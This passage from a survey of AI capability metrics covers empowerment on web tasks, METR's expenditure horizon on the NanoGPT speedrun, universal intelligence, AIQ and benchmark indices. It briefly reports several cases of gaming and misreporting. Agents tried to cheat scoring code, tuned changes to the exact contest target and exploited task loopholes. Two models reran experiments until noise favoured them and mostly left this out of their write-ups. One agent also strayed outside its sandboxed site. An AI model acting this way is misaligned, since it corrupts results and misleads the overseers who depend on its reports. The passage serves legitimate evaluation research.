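| GitLab | 0.42 bits, 11% | 0.51 bits, 14% | 0.38 bits, 12% |
| Reddit | 0.42 bits, 5% | 0.71 bits, 14% | 0.39 bits, 17% |
| Shop administration | 0.36 bits, 9% | 0.46 bits, 15% | 0.36 bits, 17% |
| Shopping | 0.50 bits, 16% | 0.69 bits, 13% | 0.55 bits, 15% |

Song and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between empowerment and discounted reward for GitLab, Reddit and shop administration. These are high, but each is based on only four models. Empowerment also follows task success less closely than it follows discounted reward. Over all four sites, o3 completed the most tasks, 99 to GPT-4o's 92, but GPT-4o had the highest empowerment on every site. GPT-4o earned more discounted reward than o3 because it usually finished in fewer steps.

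Pooling all 16 combinations of model and site lowers the correlation between empowerment and reward to 0.39, which could easily be chance with so few points. Simpler measures of variety in an agent's behaviour had weaker correlations with reward, at 0.16 for the pages it visited and 0.09 for its actions.

One reason for the weaker result is that scores differ between sites for reasons unrelated to skill. All three OpenAI models, for example, have more empowerment in the shop than in its administration pages. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) argues that empowerment is comparable between systems only if researchers describe observations at the same level of detail in each. Websites with different numbers and kinds of pages don't obviously meet that condition.

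### High scores without success

In the shopping tasks, empowerment had no clear relationship with reward. GPT-4o had the highest empowerment score of the three OpenAI models but the lowest success rate. Song and colleagues suggest that reasoning about prices was the difficult part, since all the models could move around the shop well.

Qwen did poorly on the Reddit tasks but had about as much empowerment as GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of its 106 attempts it left the copy of Reddit for outside websites, most often the real Reddit. Song and colleagues call this jailbreaking, though it looks more like Qwen confused the copy with the original. The outside pages were varied and depended on what Qwen did, so visiting them raised its empowerment without helping with the task.

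τ-bench tests agents on customer service tasks that they handle by calling software tools. In the airline tasks, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters had empowerment scores of 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits, the same order as their rewards. In the retail tasks, where the models succeeded only 3 to 7% of the time, the empowerment ranking reversed completely. The smaller models scored higher because they invented many different invalid tool calls, each of which produced a different error message. Those actions did determine what the agent observed next, so this is a flaw in using empowerment to measure ability, and a better estimator wouldn't fix it.

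True effective empowerment cannot be negative, even for a single action, so negative scores are estimation errors. In another experiment, agents had to log in to the shop's administration pages, using a password from a page whose address was in their instructions. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts when it could see its previous step. Typing a valid username or password scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing an invalid one scored −0.09 bits, which must be at least 0.09 bits too low. The gap between GPT-4o-mini and o3 on GitLab is only 0.03 bits, smaller than that error, so it may not reflect a real difference.

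The difference between valid and invalid logins is large enough to be informative, though it was statistically significant only for passwords. Song and colleagues propose using such jumps to detect when an agent gains more access than its developers intended. This method needs no list of forbidden actions, but the retail results suggest it would also wrongly flag agents that merely produce varied errors.

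### Influence without a goal

One can object that empowerment doesn't measure optimisation at all, because optimisation power depends on a preference ordering and empowerment doesn't use one. An agent that can bring about a thousand useless results scores higher than one that can bring about only two useful ones.

Song and colleagues give a partial answer, adapting a theorem from the 2024 work on assistants. For agents that look far enough ahead,

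√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β ÷ e) × average reward

where β is the agent's rationality parameter. High empowerment then guarantees a high average reward. But the proof assumes that rewards are spread evenly over all possible states, that the agent can reach every state, and that it chooses better actions exponentially more often. The "average reward" also includes a bonus for unpredictable actions. Real tasks don't fit the assumption about rewards, since people want to know what a printer costs and have no use for most of a shop's pages.

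*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has more empowerment when they cannot reach any of their goals. The person has three steps and four possible goals, and a robot decides what they can control. The robot can block the goals and offer seven switches that have nothing to do with them. The person can then flip one switch or none at each step, which gives eight choices per step and 9 bits of empowerment over the three steps. Alternatively, the robot can freeze the switches and let the person reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none, which gives 13 possible histories and 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore offer the switches and block all four goals.

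### Power over many possible goals

A year earlier, Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, had proposed a measure that counts achievable goals instead of observations. They wanted AI systems to preserve and increase the power of humans without having to guess what each person wants. Their formula is

power = log₂ Σ p(g)^ζ

where p(g) is the probability that the person would reach goal g if they tried, and the sum runs over all the possible goals. Someone who can reach any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. The person in the robot example has 2 bits when the goals are open. With the switches, the sum is zero and the power is minus infinity.

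The exponent ζ controls how much reliability matters. If ζ is 1, four goals with a 50% chance each are worth 1 bit, the same as two certain goals. If ζ is 2, the four uncertain goals are worth 0 bits, while the two certain goals are still worth 1. Heitzig and Potham chose a value above 1 so that a robot would try to reduce uncertainty. In a later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they derived the formula from axioms, one of which is that the names of goals shouldn't matter.

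Heitzig and Potham prove that empowerment is never greater than power for a single decision by a perfectly rational player, if every outcome counts as a goal and ζ equals 1. For example, the two buttons that work nine times in ten give 0.53 bits of empowerment and log₂(0.9 + 0.9), or 0.85 bits, of power.

Suppose someone secretly swaps the labels on the buttons. A person who trusts the labels gets the right lamp only one time in ten, so their power falls to log₂ 0.2, or −2.3 bits. Their empowerment is still 0.53 bits, because each button carries as much information about the lamps as before. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a more general version of this. They define goal revelation as the information a person's history carries about their goal. Goal revelation never exceeds empowerment, and high power guarantees a minimum amount of it. But rewiring the world so that every goal leads to the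 wrong outcome leaves goal revelation unchanged, so goal revelation doesn't guarantee any power.

Power can also account for human mistakes. Suppose each option on a menu fulfils a different goal, and a person is ten times as likely to choose the option they want as any other given option. With ζ at 2, the best menu has nine options and gives 1.5 bits of power. A menu of a hundred options gives −0.2 bits, because the person usually picks an option they don't want. Empowerment would rise from 3.2 bits with nine options to 6.6 bits with a hundred.

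In a small test, Heitzig and Potham trained a robot to increase the power of a person shut behind a locked door in a gridworld. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way, though it had no information about where the person wanted to go.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also checked how often the measures agree in environments not designed to separate them. They generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states and one decision per state. The same state scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in 58% of environments, and on both goal revelation and the minimum guaranteed by power in 42%. Chance agreement would be 2%. The state with the highest goal revelation was also usually near the top for empowerment, so empowerment is a reasonable rough guide in such environments. However, every outcome there was a possible goal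 and nothing was mislabelled, so neither of the failures described above could occur.

The same formula could measure the power of a language-model agent, with p(g) as the agent's success rate on each task. But this would require listing the tasks and scoring the agent on every one, which Song and colleagues hoped to avoid.

The result also depends on which goals are on the list. If every pattern of the seven switches counts as a goal too, a person who can use the switches can reach 64 patterns in three steps, which is 6 bits of power. If the switches are frozen and the four original goals are open, the person can achieve only those four goals and the unchanged pattern, which is 2.3 bits. With this longer list, the robot that offered the switches would have made the better choice.

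## AI research agents: the budget at which humans overtake them

A laboratory that wants to train the same model in less time can spend its money on human experts or AI agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the expenditure horizon in *Expenditure Horizon* (July 2026) to compare the two.

### Where the curves cross

To find the horizon, METR plots improvement against spending for an agent and for human experts, and reads off the budget at which the human curve overtakes the agent's. In a follow-up post, METR gave the formal definition:

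expenditure horizon = sup {x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

Here s_A(x) and s_H(x) are the scores that the agent and the human reach after spending x dollars. "Sup" (supremum) means, in practice, the largest x that meets the condition. x should include spending on wages, the agent's computation and experiments.

Suppose experts gain 1% for every $2,500 they spend, while an agent gains 1% with its first $500 and then nothing more. The experts catch up at $2,500, so the agent's horizon is $2,500. An agent that never improves has a horizon of $0. Because the formula uses the last crossing, an agent with a long horizon can still be behind the experts at some smaller budgets.

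The baseline is now a paid expert instead of chance. An agent that improves a program far more than random changes would can still have a horizon of $0, if experts always do better on the same budget.

### What a 1% gain costs humans

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants must reach a fixed prediction error on a fixed collection of text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips, but may change almost everything else about the training. Between May 2024 and April 2026 they set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under a minute and a half.

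METR first asked two prolific contributors about six of their records. These had taken about 142 hours of work and together cut the training time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR then had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. These estimates came to 10 hours per 1%, but they were too low for the six known records, so METR multiplied them by 1.58. That gives 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

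The contest's totals fit this figure. METR estimates that all the human work cost about $250,000. The first $50,000 or so reduced training time at a cost of only about $200 per 1%, because contestants were mostly copying known techniques. The other $200,000 cut the remaining training time by 57%, which equals about 84 successive cuts of 1% at about $2,400 each.

However, the totals depend on the same weak estimates of hours. For one record, the contributor reported 40 hours and the language model estimated about seven. METR also left out time spent on general thinking and conversation, which one contributor put at about 500 hours over a year. Spread over his 18 records, that is about 28 hours each, more than the average of 24 hours of direct work on the six records. The true cost could plausibly be $5,000 per 1%.

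METR drew the human curve as a straight line because the cost of a 1% gain stayed roughly constant as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. It doubted that the cost would stay constant over a wider range.

### Six agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

METR ran six models once each, starting from record 78, set in March 2026 with a time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent worked alone for up to five days with 32 chips and could spend up to $10,000. The software around the agents prompted them to continue, because agents often declare a task finished before trying very hard. METR also put the timer and scoring code out of the agents' reach after agents tried to cheat in earlier versions.

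An agent's raw curve shows the best time it has recorded so far, which exaggerates progress because timings vary by chance. If an agent tries sixteen useless changes and the noise in its timings has a standard deviation of 0.3%, the fastest will look about 0.5% better than the original, just as best-of-16 sampling can pick an answer whose reward-model score is too high. METR therefore re-ran each apparent improvement at least 40 times.

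The gains that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had recorded were only noise, so their horizons are $0. The other four models made real gains, with horizons from $600 to $3,300. (METR's summary rounds the range for all six models to $0 to $3,000.) Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a final program about 1.5% faster than the starting record, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. Each saved roughly a second. Each model had only one run, so the difference between these two could easily be luck.

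Some of these gains would be of little use to anyone else. The contest's maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading the training text and a change by Opus 4.8 that gave the last stage of training a larger share of a shorter schedule. But the maintainer would have rejected changes tailored to the contest's exact target error, such as freezing part of the network once the error was within 0.001 of it. About 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's would have been acceptable. Counting only those parts would lower the models' horizons to roughly $2,000 and $1,200 respectively.

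The horizons also depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Dividing a horizon by the human cost gives the agent's improvement at the crossing. For Opus 4.8 this is 0.12% in the first row, 1.32% in the second and 1.44% in the third. The horizon more than quadruples between the last two rows while the improvement hardly changes, because the agent's curve is almost flat by then. Once an agent has nearly stopped improving, the horizon is roughly its total gain multiplied by the human cost. The $14,400 horizon exceeds the budget for a run, so it is presumably based on the assumption that further spending would have brought no improvement.

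In the first row, the horizons fall sharply and GPT-5.5 moves ahead. The agents made slow progress at first, partly because they ran many wasteful experiments, which made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. If human work is cheap, experts overtake the agents almost immediately. METR expects that better software around the agents would make them cheaper without raising their final gains much.

A few thousand dollars is small compared with the $250,000 of human work already in the contest, and small by the standards of a leading laboratory. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026).

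### Newer models

Models released since then have done much better on related tasks. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models on another NanoGPT contest track, which counts training steps instead of time. The agents started from a tuned program that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600.

| Model | Best result, in steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
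|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% |

Opus 4.8 reduced the steps by 8%, compared with its gain of about 1.5% in METR's trial, probably because METR's agents started at the record and Prime Intellect's started well short of it. The results also somewhat overstate the models' performance, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising. Fable 5's best run lasted 8.7 days.

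None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and most models found similar ideas. The better models retested borderline results before giving up on them and retried ideas that had failed under an earlier version of the program. Prime Intellect did not estimate what the human record had cost, so there is no dollar estimate of the budget at which humans overtake these models.

*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* (2026) reports that Fable 5 also beat the record in a contest to train an image classifier quickly, but exploited loopholes in the task as well. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities were also getting harder to measure.

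### Why a second run does not double the gain

An agent can achieve more than a human for $1,000 but not for $10,000, even though the larger budget pays for ten runs. Cunningham and Shetty suggest an explanation in *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (2026). In their model, possible improvements are like apples at different heights on a tree. An agent picks the low ones quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high ones, while people are slower but can reach both.

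The agent that gains 1% for its first $500 will make much the same improvements in a second run from the same starting program. If the second run starts from the improved program, those improvements are already there. Ten runs therefore cost $5,000 and still gain about 1%, while experts gain 2% for the same money.

The model also predicts that earlier work by agents makes later agents look worse, because agents use up the low apples. Earlier work by humans does not change how agents compare with humans, because people take high and low apples alike and leave plenty of both. Record 78 already contained some improvements by agents, which probably shortened the horizons that METR measured.

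Starting from an older record would avoid this, but a model's training data may include later records. Claude Opus 4.7's did, and when METR started it from record 12, the model wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements". METR discarded those runs. None of the six models in the main trial showed any knowledge of records after 78.

The agents' behaviour fits the model fairly well. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them combinations of the same few settings. Human contributors more often changed the network's design or how the program used its hardware.

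The budget at which humans overtake the agents could come from the agents slowing down gradually rather than from a fixed limit on what they can find. For the newer models in the trial, each doubling of spending brought roughly the same extra gain, up to several thousand dollars. A curve of that shape never stops rising, but a rising straight line eventually overtakes it.

The contest's official history is also inconclusive. In an earlier analysis, METR classified the first 77 records by how original their ideas were. Four credited an AI agent alongside a human, and none of the four contained a deep idea. But randomly chosen human records from the same period looked similarly original, and nobody knows how much help the agents had or how often they had failed.

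Ideas that are easy to find can also produce large gains. Shallow and moderately original ideas account for a 21-fold speed-up out of the contest's total of 31-fold at that point. Cunningham and Shetty describe an AI system that made a component of AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, more than 15% faster than the best human version. The experts who set the task found its strategy similar to that of the best humans, but better executed.

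### When agents win at every budget

An expenditure horizon exists only if humans eventually overtake the agent. If the agent is ahead at every budget, the measure cannot distinguish an agent slightly cheaper than a human from one a hundred times cheaper. METR points out that if agents were ahead at every budget throughout frontier AI research, such research would count as automated under many definitions.

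METR's follow-up post lists several other ways to compare an agent with humans. The table applies them to three invented agents, with human experts again gaining 1% for every $2,500.

| Measure | 1% for $500, then nothing | 1% for every $500, without limit | 1% for every $100, without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expenditure horizon | $2,500 | None | None |
| Largest saving compared with human work | $2,000 | Unlimited | Unlimited |
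| Human spending needed to match what the agent does with $2,000 | $2,500 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Human cost of a 1% gain divided by the agent's cost | 5 | 5 | 25 |

The largest saving describes an agent's economic value better than the horizon does. A sensible laboratory would spend $500 on the first agent and then switch to human experts, having saved $2,000. But this measure also fails when the agent is always ahead of the humans.

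The measure in the last row, relative cost at a fixed score, still works for agents that always win. The formula is

s_H⁻¹(s̄) ÷ s_A⁻¹(s̄)

where s̄ is the chosen score and s⁻¹(s̄) is the spending needed to reach it. The ratio separates the two agents that never fall behind. It gives the first two agents the same value, though, because both reach 1% for $500. At a score of 2% the first agent has no ratio at all, so one should report several scores.

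METR considers relative cost the only measure in its human-based list that remains useful in this situation. In the invented example, the matching human spending in the third row also stays finite and ranks the agents correctly. Both measures work only for scores that people could reach at some price. Higher scores require measures without a human baseline, such as the agent's score for a fixed budget, its cost to reach a fixed score, or the gain from each doubling of its spending.

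### Reproducing a human discovery

Many small gains in a contest do not show whether an agent can invent something. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by the research group Epoch AI that asks agents for one new method. The comparison was SDPO, a recent training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each received 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to improve on and no internet access. Their score was

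(agent's result − existing method's result) ÷ (SDPO's result − existing method's result)

Sol reached 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and at equal training times it reached only 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 scored 2% in the full report by Owen (2026), and Owen and Bye treat that score as no improvement.

Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up did not mention the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Epoch AI therefore had to check the results by hand, much as METR did with its raw curves.

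Carrying out a known idea well was evidently difficult, so a low score does not always mean a lack of ideas. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that evidently remembered the SDPO paper, scored highest by rebuilding part of the method but still fell short of SDPO. Fable 5 also failed to match SDPO when Epoch AI gave it the paper.

Epoch AI's score doesn't include human costs, so it can't show whether 15% is good value. Suppose the work behind SDPO had cost $100,000 (an invented figure) and gains grew in proportion to spending. Then 15% of the gain would have cost $15,000 in human research, which may be more than Sol's whole run cost. In practice, research gains rarely grow that evenly, which is also why METR recommends its own measure only for problems with fairly smooth progress.

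The human baselines also differ. SDPO is a published success, and many researchers with the same brief and budget would have found nothing. METR's $2,500 is closer to an average because it includes the hours contributors spent on ideas that failed. However, an agent can achieve a positive expenditure horizon through careful tuning alone, while Epoch AI's test was designed to require a new method. Epoch AI's test also becomes less useful once new models have been trained on the paper, whereas METR can move its starting point to the latest record.

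Both designs require a numerical score for the agent to improve. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) reports on two research questions that had no such score. The agents left more than half of their budget unspent, and a curve of performance against spending is of little use for agents that stop so early. The researchers who had worked on the same questions rejected both of the resulting papers.

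Neither design covers people working with agents, which may matter more at present. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises a METR investigation of Anthropic, where staff use the company's own models in their research. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

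## One score across many environments

The expenditure horizon compares agents with humans on one problem at a time. A score for general ability has to combine results from many problems, and whoever designs it must decide how much each problem counts.

### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The corresponding formula is

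Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses each action in the light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
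- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. The total reward stays within 1 if a correct guess earns a reward of ½ in the first round, ¼ in the second and so on. With these rewards, an agent that always guesses one head is right half the time and can expect a total of 0.5, while one that always guesses two heads can expect 0.25. If the shortest program for this game had 10 bits, the game would add 0.5 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.0005, to the first agent's score. A game with a 20-bit program would have about a thousandth of the weight.

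The environments have to be weighted, because there are infinitely many and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents in many environments but rejects this argument for the weights. Occam's razor is a rule for choosing between explanations, and it isn't obvious that an environment matters more because a short program can describe it.

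*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with a complexity of up to 100 bits almost completely determine the score, although nearly all environments are more complex. How serious this objection is depends on what fits into 100 bits, and an attempt to compute the score gives some idea of what does.

### The AIQ test

Nobody can compute universal intelligence exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated it with random programs. If one writes a program by choosing bits at random, each extra bit halves the chance of getting that particular program. Short programs therefore come up more often, and the sampling does the weighting. Their test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient or AIQ, works as follows:

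1. Generate a random program in BF, a language with only eight commands, plus one that Legg and Veness added to produce random symbols.
2. Discard the program if it runs too long, or if it has no command to read the agent's actions or none to produce output.
3. Let the agent interact with the program for a fixed number of steps, each with a reward between −100 and 100.
4. Average the rewards over thousands of programs.

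Each program was run a second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero. The table ranks the agents from worst to best over runs of 100,000 steps.

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | At random |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward so far and ignores observations |
| Q(0) | Learns how much future reward each action brings after each observation |
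| Q(λ) | The same, but also gives credit to earlier actions |
| HLQ(λ) | The same, but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Learns a model of the environment and plans by simulating possible futures |

Legg and Veness expected this order. In shorter runs MC-AIXI lost its lead, because its complicated model takes longer to learn. More search consistently raised its score, as it does for Go programs.

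The sampled programs are also relevant to the objection about simple environments. Almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer, and Legg and Veness found those with fewer than five uninteresting. But once programs reached 30 symbols, many of the environments seemed incomprehensible to them. There are about ten symbols to choose from, so a 30-symbol program is roughly 100 bits long. An environment that counts as simple may therefore be too hard for a person to understand by reading its program.

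Vadinský (2016), in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, repeated the experiment with new programs and got the same ranking. Average scores ranged from about 25 to 60. Most agents' best scores were within 1.5 points of the originals, but MC-AIXI's was 4.3 points lower in the longest runs. Settings made a larger difference. Vadinský tried 840 configurations of MC-AIXI, and the averages for different groups of settings ranged from 27 to 52.

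Legg and Veness had reported that changing the number of available actions made no qualitative difference, but Vadinský found that it changed the ranking of the agents. Every agent except Freq did worse with more actions, and MC-AIXI's score fell the most, perhaps because he had tuned the agents for five actions. In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Vadinský, 2018), he judged the test reliable overall but thought its environments might not be complex enough, since the differences between agents were small.

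There is little evidence that AIQ predicts performance elsewhere. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) reports results for PPO, a popular modern reinforcement learning method. Given enough training, PPO's best score was only comparable to that of Q-learning, which dates from 1989. Legg and Veness also describe a related test by other researchers, with environments of three to nine states, in which people did no better than a simple Q-learning program. That test can't predict how differently people and the program perform at almost everything else.

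### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Chess takes fewer bits to describe in a language with a built-in command for chess moves. The language used to measure K is called the reference machine, and changing it changes every weight in the sum.

The choice of reference machine matters little when the task is only to predict a sequence, because changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that universal intelligence has no such bound. A reference machine can give 99.9% of the total weight to an environment where one first action leads to "heaven", where every reward is 1, and the other leads to "hell", where every reward is 0. Every agent that starts with the right action then scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below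 0.001, however well it does in other environments.

The same trick can put the best agent near the bottom. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, has the highest possible universal intelligence on its own reference machine. But it scores almost zero on a machine that gives nearly all the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever. Leike and Hutter also proved that any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, comes close to the top score on some machine. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

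A rigged machine can heavily favour one policy and still run any program for an ordinary machine with about ten extra bits, so requiring that such programs run with only a short translation doesn't exclude rigged machines. That requirement also leaves open which machine counts as ordinary. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines based on how easily machines simulate each other, but the calculation had no stable solution.

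Legg and Veness accepted that bad machines exist, but expected a simple and natural one to give sensible results. BF, the first they tried, gave sensible results. Vadinský's results weaken this reply somewhat, because changing only the number of actions reordered the agents.

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) suggests that the score's dependence on the choice of machine could be useful. A machine on which chess-like environments have short programs would measure chess intelligence, and other machines would measure other kinds. This is a reasonable use of the formula, but it gives up the idea of one universal score.

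The same paper also recommends symmetric machines, which give each environment the same weight as a copy with rewards and punishments swapped. An agent that ignores its rewards gains in one exactly what it loses in the other, so it scores zero, and an agent that does nothing can no longer rank first. The AIQ test reverses rewards for a similar reason. But a symmetric machine can still favour chess, and *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) acknowledges that it is hard to pin down what makes one machine inherently better than another. Ties are also a problem. *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* describes a machine on which two agents both score zero, although one in a sense strictly outperforms the other.

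### No free lunch

The trouble with reference machines is an instance of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 and Dembski and Marks relied on. If all possible problems count equally, all search methods that never check the same place twice do equally well on average.

Three boxes may each contain a coin, so there are eight possible arrangements. Three players each open two boxes. The first opens the left box and then the middle one, the second starts from the right, and the third looks in one box before deciding which to open next. Averaged over the eight arrangements, each player finds exactly one coin. Seeing what is in the first box doesn't help the third player, because whatever it contains, every other box has a coin in half of the remaining arrangements.

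Now suppose there are always exactly two coins, in neighbouring boxes. Only two arrangements are possible, and the middle box has a coin in both. A player who opens it first always finds a coin on the first try, while one who starts with the left box does so half the time. The middle box is a good choice only because of which arrangements occur.

*Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2011) proves a similar result for a finite version of universal intelligence. The result does not apply to the original formula, because that formula gives simple environments more weight.

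Every score across domains therefore depends on a distribution of problems. Such scores need not be arbitrary, because real problems have a great deal of structure and some distributions resemble them more than others. Legg and Veness thought the best complex reference machine would resemble the real world, with each challenge coming up as often as it does in life, but they used BF because such a machine would be far harder to build. Most other researchers instead use a list of tasks as their distribution.

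### Human-normalised scores in Atari games

For years the best-known list was a set of 57 Atari video games. Raw scores can't be averaged, because one game may award points in ones and another in thousands. Researchers therefore convert them with a formula given in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018), among other papers:

(agent's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

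Random play gets 0% and a reference human player gets 100%. But the score has no upper limit, so a single game can dominate the average. Suppose random play scores zero points in two games. In the first, the human scores 10 and agent X scores 200. In the second, the human scores 1,000 and agent X scores zero. Agent Y matches the human in both.

| Agent | First game | Second game | Average | Average with each game capped at 100% |
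|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2,000% | 0% | 1,000% | 50% |
| Y | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On average, X looks ten times as good as a human, though it can't play the second game at all. Capping each game's score at the human level reverses the ranking but hides any progress beyond that level. Another common choice is the median, the middle score when the scores for all the games are sorted. With 57 games, an agent could score zero in 28 of them without lowering its median.

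The human score also distorts the scale. In *Boxing*, a player's score is punches landed minus punches received. The usual reference values are 12.1 for a human and 0.1 for random play, so a nearly perfect score of 99 counts as 824%.

Atari scores predict little even about slightly altered versions of the same games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested agents trained by six methods. In ordinary *Boxing* they scored between 77 and 99. When the player's figure was red, they scored between −7 and −1, so the agent with a human-normalised score of 824% fell to about −9%. In *Bank Heist*, agents trained by five of the methods normally scored between 388 and 1,319, but all five scored zero with two police cars. Some changes did no harm, and one agent still scored 94 in *Boxing* after the players switched positions. The original scores did not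 show which changes would matter.

### Putting language-model benchmarks on one scale

Language models face hundreds of benchmarks, and few models take all of them. Old benchmarks also become too easy, so a plain average would mix scores that mean different things. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI introduced in 2025, deals with this by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together:

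expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Apart from a, this is the Elo formula with benchmarks in place of opponents. As with Elo, adding the same number to every C and D does not change any prediction. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

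Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 120, a hard one has a difficulty of 150, and a is 0.1 for both. A model with a capability of 140 should score 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. A model with a capability of 160 should score 98% and 73%. The 20-point difference in capability adds 10 percentage points on the easy benchmark and 46 on the hard one. If the weaker model is run only on the easy benchmark and the stronger one only on the hard one, their raw scores of 88% and 73% put them in the wrong order. The index corrects this as long as enough other models have been run on both.

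One number per model works only if models that are better at one thing are usually better at others, which is largely true of language models. When Epoch AI analysed benchmark results in 2025, a single general factor explained much of the variation, which is fair evidence that the index predicts scores on benchmarks outside it. However, part of this agreement arises because newer models are better at nearly everything, so it is weaker evidence about how two models released in the same month compare. A second factor distinguished models that were good at working as agents but weaker at mathematics and vision, a profile typical of Claude models at the time. The index can't show such differences, just as no single Elo rating could describe KataGo.

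A theory of intelligence can also guide the choice of tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) adapts tests that psychologists use to separate the components of human cognition, and sets 100% at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its mix of problems comes from research on people, and a machine's abilities may not correlate in the same way.

### Time horizons and how they differ between domains

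METR's time horizon measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled human. If h is a model's horizon and t is the human time for a task, the model's chance of success is roughly

1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is 50%. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, models succeeded 80% of the time at tasks about a fifth as long as their horizon, which corresponds to a β of 0.86. Unlike the expenditure horizon, this measure takes no account of what the agent spends.

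In July 2025 METR estimated horizons from benchmarks in several fields to test whether minutes of human work could serve as a common unit. For software, competitive programming, science questions and mathematics contests, the horizons of the best models ranged from 50 minutes to more than 200, and were doubling every two to six months. For operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, though they were growing at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

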